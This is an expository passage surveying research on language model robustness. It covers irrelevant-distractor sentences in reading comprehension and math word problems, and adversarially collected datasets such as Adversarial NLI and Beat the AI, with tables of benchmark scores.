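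Training against one of these weaknesses can make the other worse. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, tested the smaller version of BERT on two kinds of altered examples. The first kind, taken from AddSent and the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, changes the meaning of a text while keeping most of its words. Of these, the researchers scored models only on examples that had an answer. The second kind replaces words with synonyms and keeps the meaning. BERT scored 82.7 on the original examples, 48.8 on those with changed meanings and 73.1 on those with synonyms.

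Training BERT on meaning-changing examples alone raised its score on those to 77.8 but lowered its score on synonym examples from 73.1 to 26.4. The unanswerable questions in the training data may explain part of this drop, because Zhou and colleagues noticed that most models learned to choose "unanswerable" as a strategy. When they trained BERT on both kinds of examples, it scored 84.1 on the meaning-changing ones and 76.5 on the synonym ones, but lost almost four points on the originals.

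Their own remedy adds an explicit check to the model's output. It looks up pairs of words in WordNet and in ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, and lowers the probability of an answer if the sentence containing it contradicts the question in a name, a date or an adjective. This check raised the synonym score of the BERT model trained only on meaning-changing examples from 26.4 to 66.1, still below BERT's score before any adversarial training.

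### One irrelevant sentence in a math problem

Newer work tests large language models, which answer a written prompt, often containing a worked example or two, without fine-tuning for the task. They never train on SQuAD's passages, so they have less opportunity to learn that dataset's shortcuts. Most of this work uses arithmetic problems, and the added text is an irrelevant fact rather than an instruction to the model.

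Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, started from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school math problems. They chose 100 problems that a model could solve with at least one of their prompting methods, and added one sentence to each. The sentences came from templates that varied three things:

- the topic, which either fits the problem or does not ("The shoe size of Jack is 7");
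- the name, which may refer to someone connected with a character in the problem, such as her neighbor, or to a stranger;
- the number, which either is of a similar size to a number in the problem or its solution (within a factor of ten) or is not.

The combinations gave 58,052 altered problems. The researchers checked by hand that every sentence was acceptable English and left the solution unchanged.

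In one problem that shows how the errors arise, a bar of soap costs 8 dollars and lasts Maria two months. The question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs $12 / 2 = 6$ bars, so the answer is $6 \times 8 = 48$ dollars. The added sentence is about Maria's neighbor, who buys new shampoo and moisturizer every ten months.

OpenAI's Codex model solved the original problem. With the extra sentence, it failed under three prompting methods and made a different mistake each time. When asked to reason step by step, it calculated $8 \times 12 = 96$, as if Maria bought a bar every month. When asked to break the problem into smaller questions first, it used the neighbor's ten months and wrote that Maria buys soap "every 10 months". It then calculated $8 \times 10 = 80$ and $80 \times 12 = 960$. When asked to write a computer program, it multiplied two months by twelve to get 24 bars,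 for a total of 192 dollars. Only one of the three wrong answers used the irrelevant number, but the extra sentence seems to have disrupted the other two calculations as well.

### What helped, and how much

To save money, Shi and colleagues ran their main tests on 4,000 of the altered problems, about 40 versions of each original. They report accuracy over all versions, and also the share of the 100 original problems that the model solved in every version. For Codex, the percentages were:

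| Prompting method | Original problems | With an added sentence | Solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 95 | 72.4 | 6 |
| with an instruction to ignore irrelevant facts | | 77.8 | 15 |
| with a distractor in the worked example | | 76.8 | 14 |
| with a vote over 20 answers | 96 | 88.1 | 30 |
| Smaller questions first | 94 | 77.5 | 18 |
| with an instruction to ignore irrelevant facts | | 80.6 | 25 |
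| with a distractor in the worked example | | 80.7 | 28 |
| with a vote over 20 answers | 99 | 93.4 | 45 |

A newer model, GPT-3.5, fell from 80.0% to 68.4% with step-by-step prompting.

The most effective remedy was to have the model answer each problem 20 times and take the most common answer. In 99.7% of cases at least one of the 20 answers was right, so the models could nearly always solve the altered problem, but not reliably. Adding the instruction "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" required much less computation and worked about as well as including a distractor in a worked example. Neither lowered accuracy by much on ordinary problems. Going from one worked example to four raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.3% to 66.3%, but slightly lowered it on altered problems with more than two steps, from 70.8% to 69.4%.

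The last column of the table is a severe measure, since a single failure in about 40 versions counts against the whole problem. If errors occurred at random, a model with 93.4% accuracy would solve about $0.934^{40}$, or 7%, of the problems in every version. The model actually solved 45% in every version, so its errors must have been concentrated in certain problems.

The choice of problems also exaggerates the overall drop. The researchers kept only problems that a model had already solved, probably some of them by luck, so any rewording would produce some new errors, whether or not the added sentence was relevant. But this can't explain the differences between kinds of sentences, because all of them were added to the same problems. With step-by-step prompting, Codex scored 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it fit the topic. It also scored lower when the sentence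 used a name connected to the problem (68.3%) than when it used a stranger's name (76.6%). The size of the number in the sentence made less difference.

The pattern is similar for AddSent, where distractors worked better when they kept the question's important words. In both cases, a sentence does more damage the more relevant it looks.

### Larger models and the kiwi problem

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) repeated the idea with more recent models and a better baseline. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. The basic test, also called GSM-Symbolic, uses these templates without added clauses. Two harder tests add one or two clauses that affect the answer, such as a discount on large phone bills. A fourth test, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

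In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 25 models. The last two, o1-mini and o1-preview, are early reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

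| Model | GSM-Symbolic | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The column for relevant clauses shows that longer problems alone do not explain the failures. GPT-4o lost 7 points on problems with two more relevant clauses and 32 on problems with one irrelevant clause. The extra relevant clauses did not lower o1-preview's score. The stronger models did better on GSM-NoOp, but all of them lost at least 15 points.

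Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to teach the models through the prompt. They first showed eight solved versions of a problem without the irrelevant clause, then asked for the version that had it, so the model only had to repeat the same steps with new numbers. This did not help most of the models they report on, though some that were weaker on the standard problems did much better. They then showed eight solved examples from other GSM-NoOp problems, all of which had a clause to ignore. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This seems to contradict the finding that a distractor in the worked example helps, but that improvement was only about four points for Codex, and these models and clauses were different.

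Mirzadeh and colleagues read these results as evidence that the models match patterns from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The kiwi error looks like a pattern learned elsewhere, since "but five of them" often introduces a subtraction. They suggest more specifically that school problems in the training data contain only the information needed to solve them. If so, using every number is a shortcut that almost always works, much as picking the most similar sentence was for SQuAD. This would explain the errors without implying a general inability to reason. The broader claim is also hard to reconcile with o1-preview's score of 94% on the problems with the most steps.

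### Could the extra clause be relevant after all?

People usually mention a fact for a reason, and readers especially expect this in a math problem. A model that tries to use an odd clause may therefore be interpreting the question sensibly, but the test would still mark its answer wrong.

Some GSM-NoOp problems are open to this objection. In one, a customer buys ten loaves of sourdough at 9 dollars each and ten muffins at 3 dollars each. The task is to find how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The official answer is $90 - 30 = 60$. Both o1 models removed the donated items first and got $63 - 24 = 39$. The donation doesn't change what anyone paid, but it appears in the question as a condition, and a student could reasonably wonder why it is there.

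Other examples are less ambiguous. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies that cost 291 dollars in total, prices were 10% lower last year, and the question is how much he should pay now. The o1-preview model answered 261.90 dollars, which was last year's total. In the kiwi problem, the smaller kiwis still count toward the total. The main experiments did not include human test-takers, so it is unclear how many of the lost points come from ambiguous clauses like the one about donations. Jia and Liang did test people on their distractors, and found that people lost few points. A comparison with people would matter even more for arithmetic, because psychologists have found that irrelevant information makes some children and adults worse at solving problems.

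The off-topic sentences in Shi and colleagues' data are a better control because they have no apparent bearing on the problem. One gives Jack's shoe size in a problem about how many tickets Jeanne needs for the bumper cars. Codex still fell from 95% on the original problems to 80.7% with off-topic sentences, so models did not fail only because the added fact seemed relevant. The selection of already solved problems probably accounts for some of this drop. The larger drop for on-topic sentences may come partly from reasonable misreadings, but the errors often do not look like misreadings. For example, no reading of a sentence about a neighbor's shampoo supports the answer that Maria's soap costs 96 dollars a year.

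The instruction to ignore irrelevant facts is another check, because telling the model that not everything in the problem matters should remove much of the pressure to use every clause. Even with this instruction, Codex got more than a fifth of the altered problems wrong with step-by-step prompting. But the instruction does not say which facts are irrelevant, so a model that treated a clause as relevant could follow the instruction and still use it.

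A third approach builds irrelevance into the problem. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate each problem from a graph of reasoning steps and insert distractors into it under precise control, so the graph determines which facts matter, rather than anyone's reading of a sentence. Models were still significantly sensitive to the distractors, which affected both their choice of reasoning steps and their arithmetic.

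Sentences that are on the same topic but do not contain the answer are not always harmful. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top continuations included "love" and "football". When the researchers put a sentence about Russia's main language in front, the top continuations became "Spanish" and "Spain". The added sentence did not mention Argentina, but it made clear that the question was about actual languages. Unrelated or random text slightly lowered the model's score for the correct word, but not in the version trained to follow instructions. These results concern the next word of a short sentence, so they are weak evidence about calculations with several steps, but they show that "irrelevant context" covers texts with quite different effects.

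### How much carries over to newer models

Training on distractors can work, although AddSent retraining failed. Yang, Huang and colleagues report that training with strong distractors improved results both on problems like those in the training data and on unfamiliar ones. They also had the model explore several possible next steps, with a second model scoring each one, and this made it notably more robust on the unfamiliar problems. The benefit from training agrees with AddSentDiverse, where retraining also worked because the examples were better chosen. Yang and Huang's benchmark is synthetic, however, so these results don't yet show whether models can ignore stray facts in real documents.

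Shi and colleagues did one small test on more natural text, using questions about football games from DROP, a dataset in which the passages contain many facts that a given question doesn't need. The same instruction to ignore irrelevant information raised Codex's accuracy from 67.4% to 68.9% with step-by-step prompting, and from 73.4% to 74.4% when it answered smaller questions first. These gains are smaller than the ones on altered math problems with the same prompts. They may understate or overstate the role of distraction, because the experiment didn't test the passages with the unnecessary facts removed.

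None of these studies tested a model from 2026, and the scores for BiDAF, BERT and Codex are now of historical interest. The most recent model with a published score here is o1-preview, from September 2024. An irrelevant clause lowered its score by 15 points, compared with 32 for GPT-4o. This improvement is a reason not to apply the older error rates to current reasoning models, but it isn't enough to conclude that the weakness has gone, since o1-preview had no trouble with the longer problems but still used last year's prices to calculate Liam's bill.

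## How do people build a dataset by fooling a model, and what did Adversarial NLI find?

Each of the tests so far targeted a weakness that researchers already suspected, such as reliance on word overlap. Retraining can remove that weakness and little else, as when BiDAF learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage. In adversarial data collection, people search for a particular model's weaknesses by writing examples to fool it, and they change tactics when a trick stops working.

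*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version, a contest in which teams of "builders" submitted systems and teams of "breakers" tried to make them fail. Most of the entries were for sentiment analysis, which here meant deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Breakers saw the systems' predictions on sample sentences, then took other sentences and changed each one slightly. The original and changed sentences formed a pair, which "broke" a system if the system got one right and the other wrong. The organizers give the example of "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!", where a simple system might take "mad" as a negative word. Each of the six systems was broken by between 24% and 29% of the pairs. The breakers also supplied the correct labels, but Ettinger and colleagues found some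 of these questionable and recommended that outsiders check the labels in a future contest.

In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues had trivia experts write questions for a question-answering system while an interface showed them the system's predictions and an interpretation of those predictions. The experts edited each question until the system got it wrong, but people still had to be able to answer it. This produced a small set of difficult questions.

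In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used the idea of fooling a model to build a large dataset. They hired crowdworkers instead of experts, had other people check every example that fooled the model, and retrained the model between rounds.

### One example, step by step

The following example comes from the second of three rounds.

1. A worker receives a target label and a context, which is the dataset's name for the premise. This context is a Wikipedia passage that defines a melee weapon as "any weapon used in direct hand-to-hand combat", in contrast to ranged weapons. The target label is contradiction, which the instructions call "definitely incorrect".

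2. The worker writes a hypothesis to fit the label: "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."

3. The model reads the context and the hypothesis, and the interface shows the worker the probability it gives to each of the three labels. If the model picks the target label, the worker tries again with a new hypothesis, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. Here the model chose entailment, so the worker had fooled it.

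4. The worker explains the example. This one wrote that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat "but NOT ranged".

5. Two other people judge the label. One of them chose contradiction and the other neutral, so a third person broke the tie by choosing contradiction.

The worker earns a bonus for a hypothesis that fools the model and passes this check. At the end of the round, the researchers train a new model on the new examples and the older data. Workers then get the next group of contexts and write hypotheses to fool the new model.

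The check is necessary because the easiest way to "fool" a model is to write a hypothesis that doesn't fit the target label, so the model disagrees with the writer because the writer is wrong. If the first two verifiers agree on a label that differs from the writer's, their label replaces the writer's. If the writer and all three verifiers can't settle on a label, the researchers discard the example.

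The verifier who chose neutral for the melee example had a reasonable case, since the passage doesn't say that such weapons are useless at a distance. Most readers would infer this, but only from how people normally talk.

### Most of the training examples did not fool the model

The finished dataset has 162,865 training examples, 3,200 development examples and 3,200 test examples. The development and test sets contain only examples that fooled the model and that verifiers confirmed. The training set also contains every unverified hypothesis that the model got right and the examples on which the verifiers overruled the writer.

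Across all rounds, 9.5% of the examples fooled the model and passed the check. If this rate applies to the published dataset, about 16,000 of its 169,265 examples did so. The development and test sets used 6,400 of them, which leaves fewer than 10,000 in the training set, or about 6% of it. The rest of the training set is mostly failed attempts to fool a model. These examples may still be harder than ordinary ones because the writers were trying to be difficult, but a model trained on data of this kind mostly sees examples that an earlier model could already handle.

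Nie and colleagues compared training on verified examples that had fooled the model with training on the same number of unverified examples that had not. The verified examples gave far better results. In the later rounds, models trained on the unverified examples scored no better than chance.

The test sets have about the same number of examples for each label, so random guessing would score 33%. Some of the test examples come from workers whose writing appears nowhere in the training data, so researchers can check whether a model has merely learned particular writers' habits.

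### The three rounds

The main measure of how hard a model is to fool is the validated model error rate. It counts an example as an error only if other people confirm the label:

$$\text{validated model error rate} = \frac{\text{submitted examples that fool the model and pass the check}}{\text{all submitted examples}}$$

In round 1, workers tried to fool the larger version of BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In round 2, they tried to fool RoBERTa, whose training data also included the round 1 examples and an NLI version of FEVER, a dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The researchers trained several copies of this model from different random starting points, and the interface picked one at random for each attempt so that workers could not rely on the quirks of a single copy. Round 3 used RoBERTa again, with the round 2 examples added to its training data.

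The contexts in the first two rounds were short Wikipedia passages. Round 3 added news, fiction, transcripts of court cases and presidential debates, and instructions from WikiHow. The last column of the table covers the Wikipedia part of round 3.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Contexts | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 | 1,000 |
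| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 | 19,920 |
| Error rate before the check | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Validated model error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Tries, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) |
| Seconds per verified example, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 337 (190) |

Other people checked the examples that the model got wrong and confirmed about 62% of them in round 1, but only about half in rounds 2 and 3. A stronger model makes fewer real errors, so writers' mistakes account for a larger share of the apparent ones. Writers who have run out of easy tricks may also turn to subtle cases on which people disagree.

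Some borderline cases remain in the published data. In one story, Greg answers a survey and gives "all the information he felt comfortable sharing". The hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The model predicted entailment, which is logically correct because giving all of something includes giving some of it. The dataset's label is contradiction, and both verifiers agreed, presumably because "some" usually suggests "not all". Another hypothesis, about two films from 1978 and 2004, is that *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old". The label is entailment, which was right in 2019 but is wrong now.

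Such labels do not seem common. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist spent several hundred hours reviewing all 3,200 development examples and disagreed with 3.3% of the labels in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3. Williams and Kiela had also worked on the original dataset, so the review was not entirely independent.

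### What training on the new data did

The next table gives accuracy on the test set of each round and on MultiNLI's matched development set. Each row adds training data to SNLI and MultiNLI:

| Model and added training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, nothing added | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa, FEVER and round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |
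| RoBERTa, FEVER and rounds 1–2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa, FEVER and rounds 1–3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| BERT, nothing added | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT, round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
| BERT, rounds 1–2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
| BERT, rounds 1–3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 85.6 |

BERT trained without Adversarial NLI data scores zero on round 1 because the test contains only examples that model got wrong. Training RoBERTa on all three rounds roughly doubled its scores on rounds 2 and 3 without lowering its MultiNLI score. The scores on those rounds were still low, and a RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses came within three points of them.

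A model that had become more robust in general should also do better on attacks it hasn't trained on. RoBERTa's score on round 3 stayed between 20% and 23% until the researchers added training examples from that round. The score was low partly because the round 3 test set contains only examples that RoBERTa got wrong during collection. BERT is a fairer test because people were no longer writing examples to fool it by then. Training on rounds 1 and 2 raised BERT's round 3 score by less than five points, from 28.8 to 33.4, and adding round 3 examples raised it by another 13. The earlier rounds helped with later attacks, but much less than examples from the same round.

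The benefit also did not fully carry over to new writers. RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on the part written by workers who had contributed no training examples. BERT, with the same training data, scored 49.3% and 44.2%. Nie and colleagues call these differences negligible. The differences are small compared with the gain from training, but both models scored lower on the new writers' examples, as did a third model, XLNet, by three points.

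### Was it the fooling, or just different data?

More training data often helps, so Nie and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size. They trained one RoBERTa model on all of SNLI and MultiNLI, about 943,000 pairs, and another on a set in which Adversarial NLI examples replaced some of those pairs. With the replacement, accuracy on the development sets rose from 48.0% to 73.3% in round 1, from 24.8% to 42.4% in round 2 and from 31.1% to 40.5% in round 3. They conclude that adversarial data is more efficient than data collected in the standard way.

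The comparison rules out quantity as the explanation, but the two kinds of data differ in more than how people wrote the hypotheses. Nearly every context in Adversarial NLI is longer than twenty words, compared with 14% of the premises in SNLI and 37% of those in MultiNLI. The contexts also come mostly from different sources. Training on any examples with long Wikipedia passages might improve a model's performance on Adversarial NLI, even if the writers hadn't tried to fool a model.

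FEVER provides a partial check because its evidence also comes from Wikipedia. Adding it to the training data raised RoBERTa's score on round 1 by more than six points but did not improve its scores on rounds 2 and 3. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) similarly reports that 600,000 more training pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER added only 0.6 points on Adversarial NLI. A large supply of ordinary NLI data is therefore a poor substitute for adversarially collected data. But a proper comparison would need ordinary hypotheses about the same passages, which neither dataset has.

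In the comparison with 943,000 pairs, the new data changed scores on the older benchmarks, SNLI and MultiNLI, by at most 0.1 points, even though it had replaced about a sixth of the data written for those benchmarks. Models evidently learn a good deal about ordinary inference from the new examples too. RoBERTa trained only on Adversarial NLI scored 86.3% on MultiNLI, about as well as BERT trained on almost six times as much data from SNLI and MultiNLI.

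A further test of robustness is a set of examples that neither model nor writers had influenced. Nie and colleagues used the hard part of SNLI and a published set of stress tests, which other researchers had built by rule to contain a particular difficulty. These are the scores for RoBERTa after training on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, without and with the three adversarial rounds:

| Test | Without | With |
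|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Antonyms (matched) | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Length (matched) | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Negation (matched) | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Hard part of SNLI | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| Spelling errors (matched) | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Word overlap (matched) | 67.9 | 67.4 |

The large gain in numerical reasoning makes sense because writers in the first two rounds often fooled the model with dates, ages and other numbers. The antonym score also rose. The paper describes the new data as particularly useful for negation and word overlap too, but compared with the same model without that data, the negation score barely changed and the word overlap score fell slightly. The researchers had tuned all the models on each test's development set, so the scores do not show how a model would do on a type of difficulty it had not been tuned on.

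These results support the claim that training on examples that fool a model improves it on the kinds of problem those examples contain, which in this case prominently included problems involving numbers. They do not establish that such training makes a model robust in general.

### Did each round make the model harder to fool?

The most direct evidence that the model became harder to fool is that its validated error rate dropped from 18.33% to 8.07% after round 1. The average number of tries needed to fool it almost doubled. But the researchers had also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, added FEVER to the training data, and switched from one copy of the model to several.

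The round 1 test set gives a rough idea of how much the new model could have contributed. All of its examples had fooled BERT, yet RoBERTa got 54.0% of them right after training on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, without any adversarial examples. If 46% of the successful round 1 examples would still have fooled this RoBERTa, its error rate on the same submissions would have been about

$$18.33\% \times 0.46 \approx 8.4\%$$

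This estimate is close to the 8.07% in round 2. It leaves out hypotheses that BERT got right but RoBERTa would have got wrong, which biases it downward. Writers facing RoBERTa would also have adjusted to it. Even so, the change of model could explain most of the drop, even if the round 1 data had no effect.

The limit on tries had also risen from five to ten. A worker who never fooled the model could now add ten failures instead of five, so the higher limit would raise the average number of tries and probably lower the error rate, even if the model stayed the same.

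Comparing round 2 with round 3 is a better test, at least on Wikipedia contexts, because the type of model and the limit on tries stayed the same and the main addition to the training data was round 2. The validated error rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%, or by about one seventh. The round 3 figure comes from about 20,000 examples, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, though many of the examples came from the same writers. The median number of tries rose from four to five.

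The time people needed to fool the model is less clear evidence that it improved. The average time per verified error rose only from round 1 to round 2, although Nie and colleagues write that it went up in later rounds. On Wikipedia contexts, the mean then fell from 355 to 337 seconds and the median stayed at about 190. Experienced writers may have become faster, or higher pay in later rounds may have attracted better writers. Either change would hide some improvement in the model.

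In round 3, the model's error rate was higher on the new genres than on Wikipedia. The overall rate was 8.60%, which implies a rate of about 9.0% on contexts from outside Wikipedia. These texts may be harder, or what the model had learned from two rounds of Wikipedia passages may have been less useful for fiction or courtroom transcripts.

The drop in the error rate on Wikipedia in round 3 is reasonable evidence that another round of data made the model somewhat harder to fool, but it does not show that the data had to be adversarial. Testing that would require a control group, which the study lacks. A second set of writers would produce ordinary hypotheses for the same contexts, without a model in the loop. Researchers could then train one copy of RoBERTa on each set, have people try to fool both copies, and compare the error rates.

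### Is Adversarial NLI still hard?

GPT-3, an early large language model, scored not much above chance on Adversarial NLI in 2020, according to Williams and colleagues. By late 2024 the best models were well ahead of BERT. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan and colleagues tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families on the round 3 development set, after showing them a few solved examples. None scored above 70%, not even the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. Adversarial NLI was the hardest of the five NLI benchmarks in the study.

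The newest scores come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They gave eight large language models the context and hypothesis and asked for a one-word answer, with no solved examples and no training for the task. The Adversarial NLI scores are averages over the three test sets:

| Model | MultiNLI | Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (with reasoning) | 71.8 | 77.9 |
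| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 |

They also ran the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues had released, and it averaged 56.1%. So a 2019 model trained on this dataset can still match or beat some current models that were not. The current models can do inference, since all eight scored at least 93% on 148 new pairs that avoided the best-known cues.

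The later rounds are also still harder. OLMo 3 32B scored 74.0% on round 1, 61.1% on round 2 and 56.8% on round 3, after a correction for its general preference for one answer. OLMo played no part in the collection, so the later rounds must be harder for reasons beyond RoBERTa's particular weaknesses.

Having seen some of the text in training doesn't seem to have made Adversarial NLI much easier for models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found passages from 72% of the round 1 contexts in the training data of an earlier OLMo model, as one would expect for Wikipedia, but very few of the hypotheses. When they removed all nouns from the input, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their advantage over chance on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. High scores on Adversarial NLI therefore depend more on words that a reader would need.

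These figures probably understate what current models can do. Seven of the eight models answered without reasoning first, all eight received only one wording of the prompt, and the list leaves out several of the strongest systems of 2026. Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned, scored highest and was the only one to do better on Adversarial NLI than on MultiNLI, although it answered only the first 400 items of each task. A score in the high seventies may also be closer to a careful reader's than it looks, because individual verifiers agreed with the writer's label only 84% to 86% of the time.

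## How much does the result depend on which model people try to fool?

When Nie and colleagues changed the model in the loop for Adversarial NLI, they changed other things too, so their results can't isolate the effect of the model. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) tested this effect separately by having people write SQuAD-style questions against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa under the same protocol. They collected 12,000 questions against each model.

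### The same protocol against three models

All three models had been trained on SQuAD, where they scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 F1. A worker read a passage from SQuAD, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. The model then answered the same question, and the interface calculated the F1 between the two answers. If it was above 40%, the model won and the worker had to try again; otherwise, the worker won. With this threshold, a model didn't lose just for choosing a slightly different span, such as "New York City" instead of "New York".

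The dataset contains only questions that fooled the model, whereas most of Adversarial NLI's training examples are failed attempts. Workers earned $2 for a set of up to five questions. The whole project, including training and checking the workers, cost about $27,000, or $0.75 per question.

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often workers beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
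| Mean time per set of questions | 552 s | 722 s | 686 s |
| Questions that someone else could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human F1 on the test questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

The third row comes from a check on the development and test questions. Three other people answered each question, and the researchers kept it if at least one of them gave a matching answer. They did not check the training questions this way. If the rates were similar there, between an eighth and a sixth of the training questions have an answer that none of three other people would have matched.

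With a stronger model in the loop, more questions failed this check, and people scored lower on the questions that passed. So some of what makes these questions harder for models also makes them harder for people. A model's score of 50 F1 on the RoBERTa questions should be compared with the human score of about 74, not 100.

### Does a fresh copy of the same model fail too?

The copy of BERT that workers tried to fool has an exact match score of zero on the BERT questions, because the protocol rejected every question that copy answered correctly. Its errors might come from weaknesses that every BERT model has or from quirks of that one copy. To find out, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only its random starting values and the order of the examples.

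On the test questions, the new copies of BERT averaged 18.9% exact match, those of RoBERTa 16.1% and those of BiDAF 11.6%. So nearly a fifth of the BERT questions were difficult only for one particular copy. Most of the difficulty carried over to the new copies, since BERT scores 82.7% exact match on ordinary SQuAD questions. A model trained on new data has to score higher than these retrained copies before anyone can credit the data for the improvement.

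### Questions written against BiDAF also teach RoBERTa

Bartolo and colleagues next tested whether questions become useless for training once a better model appears. They trained each model on 10,000 questions from one source at a time. As a control, they used 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages, a comparison that Adversarial NLI lacked.

They tested every combination on all four kinds of question and on two outside datasets. One was DROP, whose writers also had to beat a version of BiDAF. The other was Natural Questions, which consists of questions that people typed into a search engine. In this table of F1 scores, "BiDAF questions" are those written to beat BiDAF, and so on:

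| Model | Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF questions | BERT questions | RoBERTa questions | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | SQuAD | 54.3 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 38.7 |
| BiDAF | BiDAF | 20.9 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 28.7 |
| BiDAF | BERT | 19.8 | 14.4 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 28.3 |
| BiDAF | RoBERTa | 20.2 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| BERT | SQuAD | 82.7 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 23.0 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
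| BERT | BiDAF | 80.6 | 61.1 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 69.8 |
| BERT | BERT | 75.7 | 57.5 | 47.9 | 40.0 | 47.6 | 65.7 |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 71.7 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 | 47.4 | 62.4 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| RoBERTa | BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| RoBERTa | BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

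The most important comparison is on RoBERTa questions, where RoBERTa scored 22.1 F1 after training on SQuAD, 41.0 after training on other RoBERTa questions, and 39.9 after training on BiDAF questions. The 1.1-point gap between the last two is smaller than the variation between training runs. BERT even did slightly better on RoBERTa questions after training on BiDAF questions (42.5) than after training on RoBERTa questions (41.2). Retraining alone can't explain gains this large, because the retrained copies of RoBERTa reached only 26.7 F1 when trained on all of SQuAD, which has almost nine times as many questions.

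So these two models learned much the same about hard questions, whichever model people had tried to fool. This is probably partly because adding any model to the loop changed the questions more than switching from one model to another. On average, the longest sequence of words that a SQuAD question shares with its passage is 3.0 words, compared with 2.2 for BiDAF questions, 2.1 for BERT questions and 2.0 for RoBERTa questions. Writers copied less from the passage even when they were trying to fool BiDAF, which finds answers largely by matching words. The questions written against the two stronger models also needed outside knowledge more often.

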